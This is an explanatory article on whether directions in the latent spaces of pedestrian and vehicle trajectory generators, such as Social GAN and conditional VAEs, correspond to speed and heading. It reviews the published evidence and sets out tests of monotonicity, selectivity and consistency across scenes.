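# Do directions in a trajectory generator's latent space track speed and heading, and does that make the model interpretable?

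## What is a latent space, and how does a trajectory generator use one?

A generative model is a program, usually a neural network, that produces new examples resembling the data it learned from. Many such models turn a short list of numbers into an output such as a picture, a melody or the path of a pedestrian. This list is called the latent vector, written $z$. "Latent" means hidden, because the numbers don't appear in the data. The latent space is the set of all values that $z$ can take. In a model of movement, the generator is the network that turns $z$ into a path, or trajectory.

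Engineers would like positions in this space to mean something. If shifting $z$ one way always made a predicted pedestrian walk faster, a test engineer could use that shift to generate a faster pedestrian, and might reasonably call that part of the model interpretable. *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reported directions for speed and for turning left or right in a model that predicts pedestrians' movements. How much this tells us about the model depends first on what $z$ is, because "latent" can refer to objects that hold quite different information.

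### The prediction task

A trajectory is a list of positions at regular time steps. Gupta and colleagues took eight positions per pedestrian, 0.4 seconds apart (3.2 seconds in all), and predicted the next eight or twelve (3.2 or 4.8 seconds) for everyone in the scene at once. Work on driving uses similar time spans with more context. For example, Cao, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment*, predicted six seconds of traffic from a map and one and a half seconds of history. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes the general task as mapping past observations to a probability distribution over futures, $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the observed past and $y$ is the future.

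The prediction has to be a distribution because one past allows many futures. For example, two pedestrians walking towards each other may each pass on the left or on the right. *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* (Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to show why averaging fails, since the average of the two ways of passing is a collision. Suppose that half of the recorded walkers in this position step one metre to the left and half step one metre to the right. A network that minimises squared distance to the recorded paths does best by predicting no sidestep, which is a path that nobody took. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that motion datasets hold only one observed future for each scene, so no training example shows the alternatives together.

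A latent vector $z$ lets a trajectory generator produce different futures from the same past. The generator takes the past and $z$ as input. For a fixed past, each value of $z$ yields one path (or a narrow spread of paths), so drawing twenty random values gives twenty candidate futures.

Some predictors have no $z$ to sample. Many current architectures instead directly output a fixed set of trajectories, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026). Diffusion models turn pure noise into a trajectory by removing the noise in many small steps. Wang and colleagues classify them as having no latent variables, though they also start from random numbers. According to Cao and colleagues, the most accurate recent models are transformers and models that predict motion token by token, as a language model predicts text. Most models with an explicit, compact $z$ belong to two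 older families.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Writing $s$ for a real trajectory, the objective is

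$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data}}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training adjusts $D$ to give real trajectories a high probability of being real and generated ones a low probability, and adjusts $G$ so that $D$ gives its output a high probability too. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, the generated trajectories end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and $D$ outputs one half everywhere. For prediction, both networks also receive the observed past. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) introduced this kind of conditioning.

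The formula constrains the generated trajectories as a population, but not which $z$ produces which trajectory. The population can also be wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the generator can map too many values of $z$ to the same output. Where that happens, changing $z$ has little or no effect on the trajectory, so directions in that part of the latent space have no meaning.

### Variational autoencoders and their conditional form

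A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds a network that runs the other way. The encoder takes a real trajectory and computes a latent vector for it, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, also call a code. The decoder, which plays the part of the generator, rebuilds the trajectory from the code. The encoder's output is a small cloud of possible codes, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension, and the model draws $z$ at random from that cloud. Training maximises

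$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s)}[\log p(s \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$, the prior, is usually a standard Gaussian: a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The expression is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the trajectory. Its first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and so penalises codes that stray from the prior. Thanks to that penalty a user can later discard the encoder, draw $z$ from the Gaussian, and expect the decoder to return something plausible.

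The penalty also sets a price on information. For one dimension with a Gaussian code it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right).$$

A dimension with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every trajectory adds no penalty and carries no information. Narrowing $\sigma$ to 0.1, so that the dimension can record a value with some precision, adds about 1.8 to the penalty even if $\mu$ stays at 0. Training therefore tends to store only information that improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds. Neither the reconstruction term nor the penalty explicitly includes speed, heading or any other behavioural factor, meaning a property of movement that people name and measure.

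The conditional VAE, or CVAE, fits the same machinery to prediction. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, introduced it for tasks in which one input has many possible outputs. The quantity to maximise is now

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x, y)}[\log p(y \mid x, z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

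The model learns to rebuild the future from the past and a code $z$, while a divergence term keeps the code close to what a second network, the prior network, predicts from the past alone. During training, the encoder receives both the past $x$ and the true future $y$. At prediction time the future is unknown, so the model draws $z$ from the prior network instead. Sohn and colleagues noted this mismatch, since rebuilding a future that the encoder has already received is easier than predicting it. The divergence term is meant to narrow the gap.

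A CVAE's latent variable can be discrete. In their tutorial, Ivanovic and colleagues let theirs take one of 25 values, and found that the trained model gave non-negligible probability to only a few at a time. These appeared to correspond to behaviors such as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopping. But they caution that a meaning for each latent value is "by no means guaranteed". Cao and colleagues similarly note that, when the latent variables are continuous, nothing in the standard training loss ties a latent dimension to an attribute.

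### Noise, codes and activations

Suppose a pedestrian has walked at 1.4 metres per second for the last few seconds and is about to slow to 0.9. The source of a "latent" quantity determines whether it can encode either speed.

In Social GAN, $z$ is noise drawn from a standard Gaussian and joined to a summary of the pedestrian's past. Because $z$ is statistically independent of everything observed, it cannot contain the pedestrian's observed speed. It can select among the continuations that the past leaves open, such as slowing down. A "speed direction" in this noise can therefore mean faster or slower than this pedestrian would otherwise have gone, and the same $z$ may produce a slow walk in one scene and a run in another. A plain GAN also has no encoder, so it offers no direct way to recover the $z$ that would have produced a recorded trajectory.

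A VAE trained on whole trajectories differs in that its decoder gets no separate copy of the past, so the code must carry everything needed to redraw the path, including both speeds. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, studied a model of this type that compresses a highway manoeuvre into ten numbers. The manoeuvre has 100 time steps, each with three channels (time, lateral position and forward speed). Speed makes up a third of the input and the model must reproduce it, so the ten numbers should contain some information about it. The open questions are how they encode speed and whether one direction is enough to control it.

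The code of a CVAE carries more information than noise but less than a full description of the trajectory. The decoder already has the past, so $z$ only needs to encode the slowdown, not the speed of 1.4. How strictly training enforces this depends on the prior. Under a fixed prior that ignores the past, which Sohn and colleagues allow as a simpler variant, training penalizes a repeated fact as much as a new one. When a prior network computes the prior from the past, the code can repeat facts about the past with little or no penalty, because the prior network can supply them too. Two CVAEs with the same formula may therefore differ in whether a direction in $z$ reflects absolute speed or only a change of speed.

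Hidden activations are the numbers a network computes in its inner layers as it processes an input. Some researchers also call these a latent space, although they are not sampled from a prior. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) examined such activations in three transformer-based motion predictors. The inputs included past positions, orientation, acceleration and speed, along with map data and traffic lights, and the hidden states had 128 dimensions. Because past speed is in the input, finding a direction for it among the activations shows that the network has kept that information in an accessible form. Future speed can appear there only to the extent that the past predicts it. A speed direction in a GAN's input noise would be more surprising, because the noise initially has no relation to speed and training would have to create one.

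### Dimensions, directions and traversals

If a generator's latent vector has only two numbers, every $z$ is a point on a plane with one latent dimension on each axis, and we can draw the predicted path at each point. A latent direction is any straight direction across the plane, including a diagonal one, along which both numbers change together. In a traversal, we move $z$ along one direction and watch how the predicted path changes.

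On one such sheet, the paths might grow longer from left to right, which means faster walking, and bend more from bottom to top, so each axis controls one factor. If we rotate the drawings by 45 degrees but keep the axes fixed, the model can still produce exactly the same paths, but moving right now both lengthens and bends them. Only a diagonal move lengthens them without bending them, so speed still corresponds to a direction but no longer to one of the axes.

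In symbols, a traversal starts at a point $z_0$ and visits

$$z(\alpha) = z_0 + \alpha u,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length one that gives the direction and $\alpha$ is the distance travelled. On the turned sheet the speed direction is roughly $u = (0.71, 0.71)$. Mammen and colleagues walk along single axes: they start from the average code in the training set and move one dimension at a time from three standard deviations below to three above, measuring the decoded manoeuvre along the way. Everything else must stay fixed, which includes the observed past and, in a scene with several road users, the latent vectors of the others. Otherwise a change in the output might have some other cause. Real models have more than two dimensions, often ten or thirty-two, and while axes are few enough to try one by one, directions are without number.

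### What the standard errors measure

Researchers usually score trajectory predictors by two distances between the predicted positions $\hat{y}_t$ and the recorded positions $y_t$. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all $T$ predicted steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T \rVert.$$

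ADE and FDE measure how far a predicted path is from the real one, but not whether the error was in speed or heading. If a twelve-step prediction gets 0.1 metres further ahead of the real pedestrian at each step, its ADE is 0.65 metres and its FDE is 1.2 metres. A prediction that falls behind or drifts sideways by 0.1 metres at each step gets the same two scores.

Models that produce several futures are usually scored only on the one closest to what actually happened. Gupta and colleagues drew twenty samples per scene for their main results and as many as 100 in a further test, and *CAMNet* (2025), a study of vehicle prediction, used six. This avoids penalizing a model for plausible futures that did not happen. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports the average error instead, on the grounds that nobody can pick out the best sample in advance and that the minimum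 error rewards "lucky" samples. Neither formula includes $z$, so neither score shows where in latent space a path came from or what paths nearby points would produce.

Cao and colleagues compared two CVAE predictors with 32 latent dimensions each, one ordinary and one with extra training to tie its first dimension to speed. On the best of five samples, their displacement errors were nearly equal, with an ADE of 2.62 metres and an FDE of 5.62 metres for the ordinary model, and 2.63 and 5.57 for the other. They then set the first latent dimension to nine rising values and checked whether a higher value ever gave a slower prediction. This happened for 82 per cent of the 9,041 road users in the test set with the ordinary model, and for 0.01 per cent, or about one, with the other. These results come from the best of three training runs, and the check covered only one of the ordinary model's 32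 dimensions, so speed may well lie along some other direction in that model. Even so, an engineer who saw only the displacement errors could not have told which model had a working speed control.

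## What did Social GAN and other early models report?

Gupta and colleagues evaluated Social GAN mainly by its displacement errors, but they also examined its latent space in one short paragraph and one figure. How much we can conclude from that analysis depends on where the latent vector $z$ enters the model and how the model learns to use it during training.

### How Social GAN builds a prediction

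Social GAN first summarises each person's past. At every time step, a small network turns the person's coordinates into 16 numbers, and a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) combines these with its summary of the earlier steps. After eight steps, this summary, called the hidden state, is a list of 16 numbers. The model uses the same weights for everyone in the scene but keeps a separate hidden state for each person, which at this point contains no information about other people.

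A pooling module then adds information about the other people. For each person $i$, it joins everyone's hidden state with their position relative to $i$, runs each pair through a small network, and keeps the largest value in each output dimension across all pairs. The result is a vector $P_i$ whose length is the same for any number of people.

Only now does the model add noise:

$$c_i = \gamma(P_i, h_i), \qquad d_i = [c_i, z].$$

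Here $h_i$ is the encoder's summary of person $i$, $\gamma$ is another small network, $z$ is a draw from a standard Gaussian, and the square brackets join two lists end to end. The list $d_i$ has 32 numbers and is the first hidden state of the decoder, a second LSTM that predicts future positions one at a time, using each as input for the next. Because $z$ enters only at the start, it affects the twelfth predicted position through twelve nonlinear updates. The design does not require speed or heading to be proportional to a coordinate of $z$.

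The discriminator has its own encoder, which processes the observed path followed by either the real or the predicted future path. A small network then turns the encoder's last hidden state into a real-or-fake score.

### The variety loss

Gupta and colleagues found that when they trained this design with the discriminator and a plain distance to the recorded future, its outputs were "not very sensitive to changes in noise" and closely resembled one another. This is the averaging problem again, since a plain distance favours one middle path.

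Their remedy was the variety loss. For each scene the generator draws $k$ values of $z$ and produces $k$ predictions, of which only the closest counts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{variety}} = \min_{1 \le j \le k} \big\lVert Y_i - \hat{Y}_i^{(j)} \big\rVert_2,$$

where $Y_i$ is the recorded future of person $i$ and $\hat{Y}_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th prediction.

In the earlier example, walkers step one metre to the left half of the time and one metre to the right otherwise. A generator that always predicts no sidestep is 1 metre off. A generator in which $z$ selects a side at random has the same average error with a single try, since it is exactly right half of the time and 2 metres off the other half. With twenty tries, it misses the recorded side only if all twenty are wrong, which happens about once in a million scenes, while the generator without a sidestep is still 1 metre off. The variety loss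 therefore rewards a generator for letting $z$ change the path.

The published errors fit this account. Without the variety loss, Social GAN's average displacement error over twelve steps was 0.74 metres with one sample per scene and 0.67 metres with the best of twenty. Training with the variety loss at $k = 20$ reduced the best-of-twenty error to 0.58 metres. Gupta and colleagues raised $k$ up to 100 and saw errors fall by a third on average. Some of this gain is expected, because the training loss and the test score both count only the best sample.

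The loss also distorts how often the model predicts each kind of path. Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that for large $k$ the best distribution under this loss is approximately the square root of the true one, rescaled to sum to one. This is because another sample in a crowded region hardly lowers the expected error, while a sample in a rarely visited region can prevent a large error. If 80 per cent of walkers pass on the left and 20 per cent on the right, with the same spread on each side, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the ideal generator under this loss sends a third of its walkers to the right.

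Social GAN also has a discriminator, which pulls its predictions towards the true distribution, so the square root may not apply exactly. Thiede and Brahma tested one of the released models on videos of a street corner. They raised the model's predicted densities to a power and looked for the exponent that made the recorded positions most probable. An exponent of 2 would exactly undo a square root. They found 2.50 for the first predicted step and 1.63 for the second, so the model had spread its predictions too widely at both steps. At the third step the best exponent was below 1, which they took as a sign that the model had not learned the distribution well enough for the correction to make sense.

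Distance in $z$ along a traversal is therefore a poor guide to how common a behaviour is. A Gaussian coordinate exceeds 2 in about one draw in forty, but the walking speed the model produces there may be far rarer among real pedestrians. The loss also does not favour any particular arrangement of the latent space. Like the GAN objective, it does not depend on which $z$ produced which path, so it can make the noise affect the paths without making any direction correspond to speed.

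### Four sentences and a figure

Social GAN's paragraph on "Structure in Latent Space" explains that moving through the latent space may show how the model generates diverse samples, and that ideally the network would impose some structure there. It gives the result in one sentence, reporting that "certain directions in the latent space were associated with direction and speed". The figure has one panel for heading and one for speed. According to its caption, varying $z$ along different directions with the same observed past leads to predicted paths that go "either right/left or fast/slow on average". Gupta and colleagues kept this wording in the version they published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and added no measurements.

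They did not explain how they found the directions or how many they tried. This matters because wherever predicted speed responds smoothly to $z$, there is almost always some direction that raises it. So once the variety loss had made the outputs depend on the noise, anyone who searched a single scene could expect to find a "speed direction" for that scene. The result would be much more informative if the same direction also raised speed in scenes that weren't used to find it.

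The phrase "on average" doesn't settle this, because Gupta and colleagues did not specify whether they averaged over scenes, people or random draws of the noise. If a step along some direction sped up two thirds of pedestrians by 0.3 metres per second and slowed the rest by the same amount, the average speed would rise by 0.1 metres per second, even though a third of the pedestrians would slow down. Without effect sizes, a reader also can't tell whether the fast end of the traversal is a brisk walk or a barely visible change.

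Gupta and colleagues also reported no measurements of side effects. A direction that makes people walk faster may also turn them to the left, and a direction that turns them may slow them down. Ruling this out would require measuring heading along the speed direction and speed along the heading direction.

### Whose noise is it?

In a scene with several people, it also matters whether they all share one $z$. The formula for the decoder's first state gives $z$ no index for the person, which suggests one shared vector but doesn't prove it. In the example training script released with the model's code (Gupta and Johnson, 2018), $z$ has eight numbers, which leaves 24 of the decoder state's 32 numbers for the past. The script also selects "global" noise, so the program draws one $z$ per scene and copies it to every person. But the default listed in the documentation is a separate $z$ for each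 person.

We therefore can't tell from the example script how Gupta and colleagues made their figure. The script also differs from the published set-up in other ways. For instance, its encoder state has 32 numbers instead of 16. The released models come with their own stored settings, and Gupta and Johnson reported that these models predict better than the ones in the paper. On one of the five datasets, a hotel entrance, the released version without pooling has an average error of 0.48 metres over twelve steps, compared with 0.72 in the paper.

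If everyone shares one $z$, moving it along a direction changes the whole scene, so an engineer could not use a speed direction to speed up only one pedestrian. But sharing can help pedestrians avoid collisions. In the example script, pooling happens only once, before the noise enters, so the decoder for one person never receives another person's draw. With separate draws, two people walking towards each other might collide because one sidesteps to his own left and the other to his own right. A shared draw can send each of them to their own left, so they pass safely.

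Giving way is harder to produce with shared noise, because one person has to slow down while another keeps going. The same $z$ must then affect people differently, depending on their past movements. Gupta and colleagues showed a scene like this, where one person turns suddenly and another slows markedly in the same sample. If that model used shared noise, the same value of $z$ set one person's heading and the other's speed. Moving along a latent direction that raises the average speed in a scene could therefore slow some of the people in it.

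Separate noise for each person avoids this but makes a scene's latent space larger. Five people would have 40 noise values, and a traversal for one person would have to keep the other four people's 32 values fixed.

Gupta and colleagues released twenty trained Social GAN models, which cover two versions of the design, five datasets and two prediction lengths. Each model has its own latent space, so finding a speed direction in one gives no reason to expect the same direction to control speed in another. The code lets users supply chosen noise in place of random draws, so the missing measurements would not be difficult to make.

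### A generator for two vehicles

Ding, Wang and Zhao (2018) examined latent dimensions more systematically in *A New Multi-vehicle Trajectory Generator to Simulate Vehicle-to-Vehicle Encounters*. They trained a VAE on GPS records from about 3,500 vehicles to generate the paths of two vehicles meeting in traffic. The encoder processes both complete paths, forwards and backwards in time, and computes a code of ten numbers. The decoder has one branch per vehicle, and each branch uses the other's hidden state from the previous step, which keeps the two paths coordinated.

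A VAE trained on whole trajectories could in principle encode speed and heading themselves, but Ding and colleagues' model can't represent speed in metres per second. Before training, they stretched or shortened every recording to 50 points and rescaled the coordinates to lie between −1 and 1. Two encounters along the same paths look identical afterwards, even if one was twice as fast. The model can still represent a vehicle that speeds up during the encounter, or one that moves faster than the other vehicle.

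To test a dimension, they varied it from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and held the other nine fixed. They illustrated the results with three series of generated encounters. In the first, the vehicles go from driving in the same direction to meeting each other, and in the second, they go from driving in opposite directions to meeting. In the third, both paths rotate on the map. This is the closest of the three to a control for heading, but it turns both vehicles together.

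They also plotted the distance between the vehicles and one vehicle's speed and changes of direction for different values of the first dimension. As that dimension rose from −1 to 1, the distance first shrank and then grew, so increasing the value does not always move the vehicles further apart. Speed also changed, but Ding and colleagues did not report by how much. The changes in both distance and speed suggest that this dimension controls more than one behavioural factor, though the two are hard to separate when vehicles approach each other.

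Their most original contribution was a measure of disentanglement, the property that each latent dimension corresponds to one factor and each factor to one dimension. It works as follows:

1. Choose one latent dimension and draw many random values for it, while the other nine stay fixed.
2. Decode each resulting latent vector into a pair of paths.
3. Pass these paths through the encoder to obtain new codes.
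4. Compute the variance of each of the ten new numbers.
5. Repeat with ten levels of spread in the random values, from 0.1 to 2.8, and then for every other dimension.

If the dimensions are independent, only the chosen one should vary in the new codes. Ding and colleagues found this pattern in their model. In a simpler VAE they built for comparison, varying the eighth dimension also changed the first and the fifth. Two other dimensions of the simpler VAE had a variance of about 1 for every input, which indicates that they carried no information.

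But the measure compares codes only with other codes, not with speed or heading. Suppose a model has two dimensions, one that makes vehicles go faster and turn left and another that makes them go faster and turn right. An encoder can recover both values exactly from the finished path, so the model would get a perfect score even though each dimension changes both speed and heading. The result therefore supports the claim that the ten dimensions don't interfere with each other, but not Ding and colleagues' stronger claim that changing one code leaves other features unchanged. They also found that, for both VAEs, the new codes varied much more than the values they had put in, and concluded that neither model was robust. The encoder evidently did not recover the codes from the decoder's paths as accurately as the measure requires.

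Ding and colleagues also trained an InfoGAN, a type of GAN with an extra reward for codes that another network can recover from the output. Several of the codes had almost no effect: the last three rows of generated paths, each of which varied one code, looked nearly the same. The distance between the vehicles hardly changed with $z$ either. They attributed this to unstable training and the known tendency of GANs to map many values of $z$ to similar outputs. Because this was a single implementation, built as a baseline for their own model, it is weak evidence about InfoGANs in general. But the result resembles what Gupta and colleagues saw before they added the variety loss, and it shows that a traversal can fail because the output barely changes.

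### Later work on the same noise

*Social-BiGAT* (2019), another GAN for pedestrians, learns a reversible mapping between each scene and its noise vector, following an earlier image model called BicycleGAN. Mapping paths back to noise makes it harder for the generator to ignore $z$. It also offers a way to estimate which $z$ would have produced a recorded path, which a plain GAN lacks. The model still doesn't assign speed or heading to a particular direction in the latent space.

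An undergraduate thesis at the University of Illinois, *Interpretable Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Using Social GAN and Social GCNN* (Shin, 2021), made a stronger claim about Social GAN. Shin started from the original Social GAN training set-up and explored the model's latent code. According to the abstract, disentangling the latent space makes it possible to vary single attributes of the trajectories without affecting others, and so to identify and control various pedestrian behaviours. Gupta and colleagues had made no such claim about selectivity, the degree to which a direction changes one factor and leaves the others alone. The only measures named in Shin's abstract are the average and final displacement errors, which cannot test selectivity, and the abstract gives no effect sizes for the latent directions.

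Researchers ran more of the missing tests on later models of vehicle motion. Cao and colleagues tested whether increasing one latent dimension consistently raises speed from scene to scene. Mammen and colleagues measured effect sizes, side effects and differences between types of manoeuvre in their highway VAE, and compared its dimensions with a simple statistical compression of the same data. Both teams' models have encoders and were trained on road traffic, so their results can't confirm or refute what Gupta and colleagues reported about pedestrians and random noise.

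## What has to be true for a direction to mean "speed"?

Gupta and colleagues wrote that certain directions in Social GAN's latent space were "associated with" speed, which could mean anything from a loose correlation to a control that works on every pedestrian. The table below separates six possible claims, roughly in order of strength. In it, $v(x,z)$ is the speed of the path the generator produces from an observed past $x$ and a latent vector $z$, $h(x,z)$ is the angle through which that path turns, $u$ is the direction being tested, and $e_k$ is the direction of the $k$-th latent axis. A direction that passed every test would be a dependable speed control, but this would not settle whether we understand the model.

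| Claim | Formula | Test |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ predicts speed | $v \approx w \cdot z + b$ | Fit a simple model on some trajectories, score it on others |
| Moving along $u$ changes speed | $v(x, z+\alpha u) \neq v(x,z)$ | Generate paths along a traversal and measure their speed |
| The response is monotone | $v(x, z+\alpha u)$ rises whenever $\alpha$ rises | Compare every pair of points on the traversal |
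| The response is selective | $h(x, z+\alpha u) \approx h(x,z)$ | Measure turning and other factors on the same paths |
| It holds across scenes | The same $u$ works for nearly every $x$ | Count the failures in fresh scenes |
| The direction is a single dimension | $u = e_k$ | Compare the best single dimension with all of them together |

An imaginary generator with two latent dimensions shows how these claims come apart. Its walkers have

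$$v = 1.2 + 0.3\,z_1 \ \text{metres per second}, \qquad h = 20\,z_2 \ \text{degrees},$$

with both dimensions drawn from a standard Gaussian. About 95 per cent of draws of each dimension lie between −2 and 2, so most walkers go at 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second and turn by at most 40 degrees to either side. Along the first axis, all six claims hold. A step of one unit at 45 degrees between the axes covers 0.71 units of each, so it changes the speed by 0.21 metres per second and the turn by 14 degrees. This diagonal is still a direction that makes people walk faster, and it does so steadily and in every scene. But it is not selective, and it is not a latent dimension.

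### Predicting speed and changing it

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a factor from $z$. The usual linear probe predicts $\hat{v} = w \cdot z + b$, and its score on trajectories that it was not trained on is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (v - \hat{v})^2}{\sum (v - \bar{v})^2},$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the mean speed. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0. For the imaginary walkers, the probe finds $w = (0.3, 0)$ and $b = 1.2$ and scores 1. Mammen and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same task. If the network does much better than the linear probe, $z$ contains the information, but not in a form that one straight direction captures. As a control, they ran both probes on random vectors, which should score about 0.

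If an encoder computed $z$ from a recorded path, a probe on $z$ tests the encoder, not the decoder. Suppose the walkers' model had a third latent dimension, $z_3$, into which the encoder copied the speed, but the decoder ignored it. A probe on $z_3$ alone would score 1, but changing $z_3$ would not affect the generated path. Mammen and colleagues gave this possibility as their reason for both probing the latent values and measuring what happened when they changed them.

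This also happens in practice. In *Is Disentanglement enough?*, Pati and Lerch (2021) trained VAEs on two-bar melodies composed by an algorithm, so that they could measure attributes such as rhythm and scale in any output. Their three training methods each tied every attribute to its own latent dimension. With one method, the encoder sorted real melodies neatly by scale along the scale dimension, but moving along that dimension did not change the scale of the decoded melodies in the part of the latent space that they plotted. Pati and Lerch attributed this to weak decoders with "holes" in their latent spaces. When they decoded 10,000 random points from this model, on average only 24 per cent of the outputs had a valid value for a given attribute, compared with 45 and 54 per cent for the other two methods. A hole would be harder to notice in a trajectory model, because speed can be measured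 for any path, even an unrealistic one.

For the noise $z$ fed to a GAN, evidence that it predicts speed comes closer to being evidence that changing it changes speed. The program draws $z$ at random before generating the path, so a reliable correlation between $z$ and the generated speed can only arise because $z$ affects the speed.

### Range and monotone response

Even a tiny change in speed would satisfy the second claim, so a useful test also measures the size of the change. Mammen and colleagues divided each change by the standard deviation of that factor in the dataset and treated anything above 0.1 as practically significant. In the example, the standard deviation of speed is 0.3 metres per second. Increasing $z_1$ by 0.2 adds 0.06 metres per second, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is above the threshold. The threshold is a convention, and a test engineer who needs a pedestrian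 to run would want a much larger change.

The formula for the imaginary walkers also gives a speed of −0.3 metres per second at $z_1 = -5$. Speed can't be negative, so a real generator must do something else there, such as level off, reverse or produce nonsense. A claim about a direction therefore needs a stated range. Two or three standard deviations either side of the mean is sensible, because few values in training fell outside it.

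A monotone response only rises or only falls within the range. Mammen and colleagues checked for a consistent direction using the correlation between the distance moved and the measured factor, but a high correlation can hide a reversal. If the speeds at $z_1 = -3, -2, \ldots, 3$ were 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.5 metres per second, the correlation would be 0.94, even though the last step slows the walker down. Cao and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a single reversal is a failure, but it counts a drop of a millimetre per second the same as a drop of a metre per second. Reporting the largest reversal alongside the number of violations would help.

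A monotone response can still be curved, so doubling the step does not double the change. To check for this, Mammen and colleagues fitted polynomials to the response and noted the lowest degree that fitted well. Curvature makes it harder to request an exact speed, but a user who only wants a faster walker can ignore it. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that a monotone relation allows intuitive navigation even if it is not linear.

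### Selectivity

To compare a change in speed with a change in turning, they need a common unit. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, scored interventions on language models by dividing the intended change by the sum of the unintended ones. Adapted to movement, with each change divided by the factor's standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

$$S(u) = \frac{\lvert \Delta v \rvert / \sigma_v}{\sum_{j} \lvert \Delta f_j \rvert / \sigma_j},$$

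where the $f_j$ are the other factors. For the walkers, a unit step along the diagonal changes both speed and turn by 0.71 standard deviations, so $S = 1$. A direction only 10 degrees away from the first axis scores 5.7, and along the axis itself the denominator is zero and the score is infinite.

Mueller and colleagues labelled sentences by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and chose the learned feature in each model's activations that correlated best with each label. They then raised that feature and measured the effect on all the labels. The average selectivity, which is the intended change divided by the sum of the unintended changes, was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and on how they had learned the features. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. The score also falls as researchers measure more side effects, so it is only comparable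 between tests that use the same list of factors.

They also found that raising two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This isn't evidence that each feature controls only its own concept, because effects can also add when each direction changes both factors. For the walkers, a unit step along one diagonal adds 0.21 metres per second and 14 degrees, while a unit step along the other adds 0.21 metres per second and −14 degrees. Taking both steps adds 0.42 metres per second and no turn, which is exactly the sum of their separate effects.

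Selectivity also depends on which factors are listed. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, point out that rectangles can be described equally well by length and width or by width and diagonal. Similarly, a walker's velocity can be described by speed and heading or by its eastward and northward components. If the walker is heading north-east, a latent direction that changes only speed is perfectly selective under the first description but not under the second, because it changes both components.

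Some side effects are unavoidable. A faster walker covers more ground in 4.8 seconds, so the extra distance should not count against a speed direction. Other side effects reflect correlations in the data. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose colour depends on its type. Similarly, drivers slow down for sharp bends, so a generator that has learned this may straighten a vehicle's path as it speeds up. A perfectly selective speed direction would then have to produce combinations of speed and turning that real drivers avoid.

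### The same direction in another scene

So far, the imaginary generator has behaved the same way everywhere. Now add a second kind of scene in which the effect of the first dimension is reversed:

$$v = 1.2 - 0.3\,z_1.$$

At $z_1 = 1$, walkers in the first kind of scene move at 1.5 metres per second and those in the second at 0.9. If the two kinds are equally common, the average speed is 1.2 metres per second at every value of $z_1$. Someone who plotted only the average would conclude that $z_1$ is unrelated to speed, although each unit change in $z_1$ changes every walker's speed by 0.3 metres per second. A linear probe trained on both kinds of scene together would score 0 and lead to the same conclusion.

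An uneven mixture is more misleading than an even one, which is why the words "on average" in Social GAN's caption are a problem. If moving along the direction raises speed in 80 per cent of scenes and lowers it in the rest, the plot still shows a clean, slightly weak speed control.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, described this problem for statistical models in general and proposed plotting one curve for each case instead of a single average curve. For a trajectory generator, that would be one curve per scene, or per person if each person has their own latent vector. The reversed scenes then show up as lines sloping the other way.

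When Cao and colleagues raised the first latent dimension of their ordinary predictor, the average speed over the test set stayed between 6.32 and 6.34 metres per second. In the scene they plotted, however, some road users sped up and others slowed down, so a steady average doesn't show that the dimension has no effect on speed. If every road user had responded monotonically, with half speeding up and half slowing down, the violation rate would have been 50 per cent instead of 82. Probably either many road users both sped up and slowed down along the same traversal, or more slowed down than sped up. The violation rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities, and it doesn't measure the size of the changes.

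A direction can also increase speed in every scene but by inconsistent amounts. If it adds 0.3 metres per second in one scene and 0.05 in another, a user who wants a particular increase would have to calibrate it for each scene.

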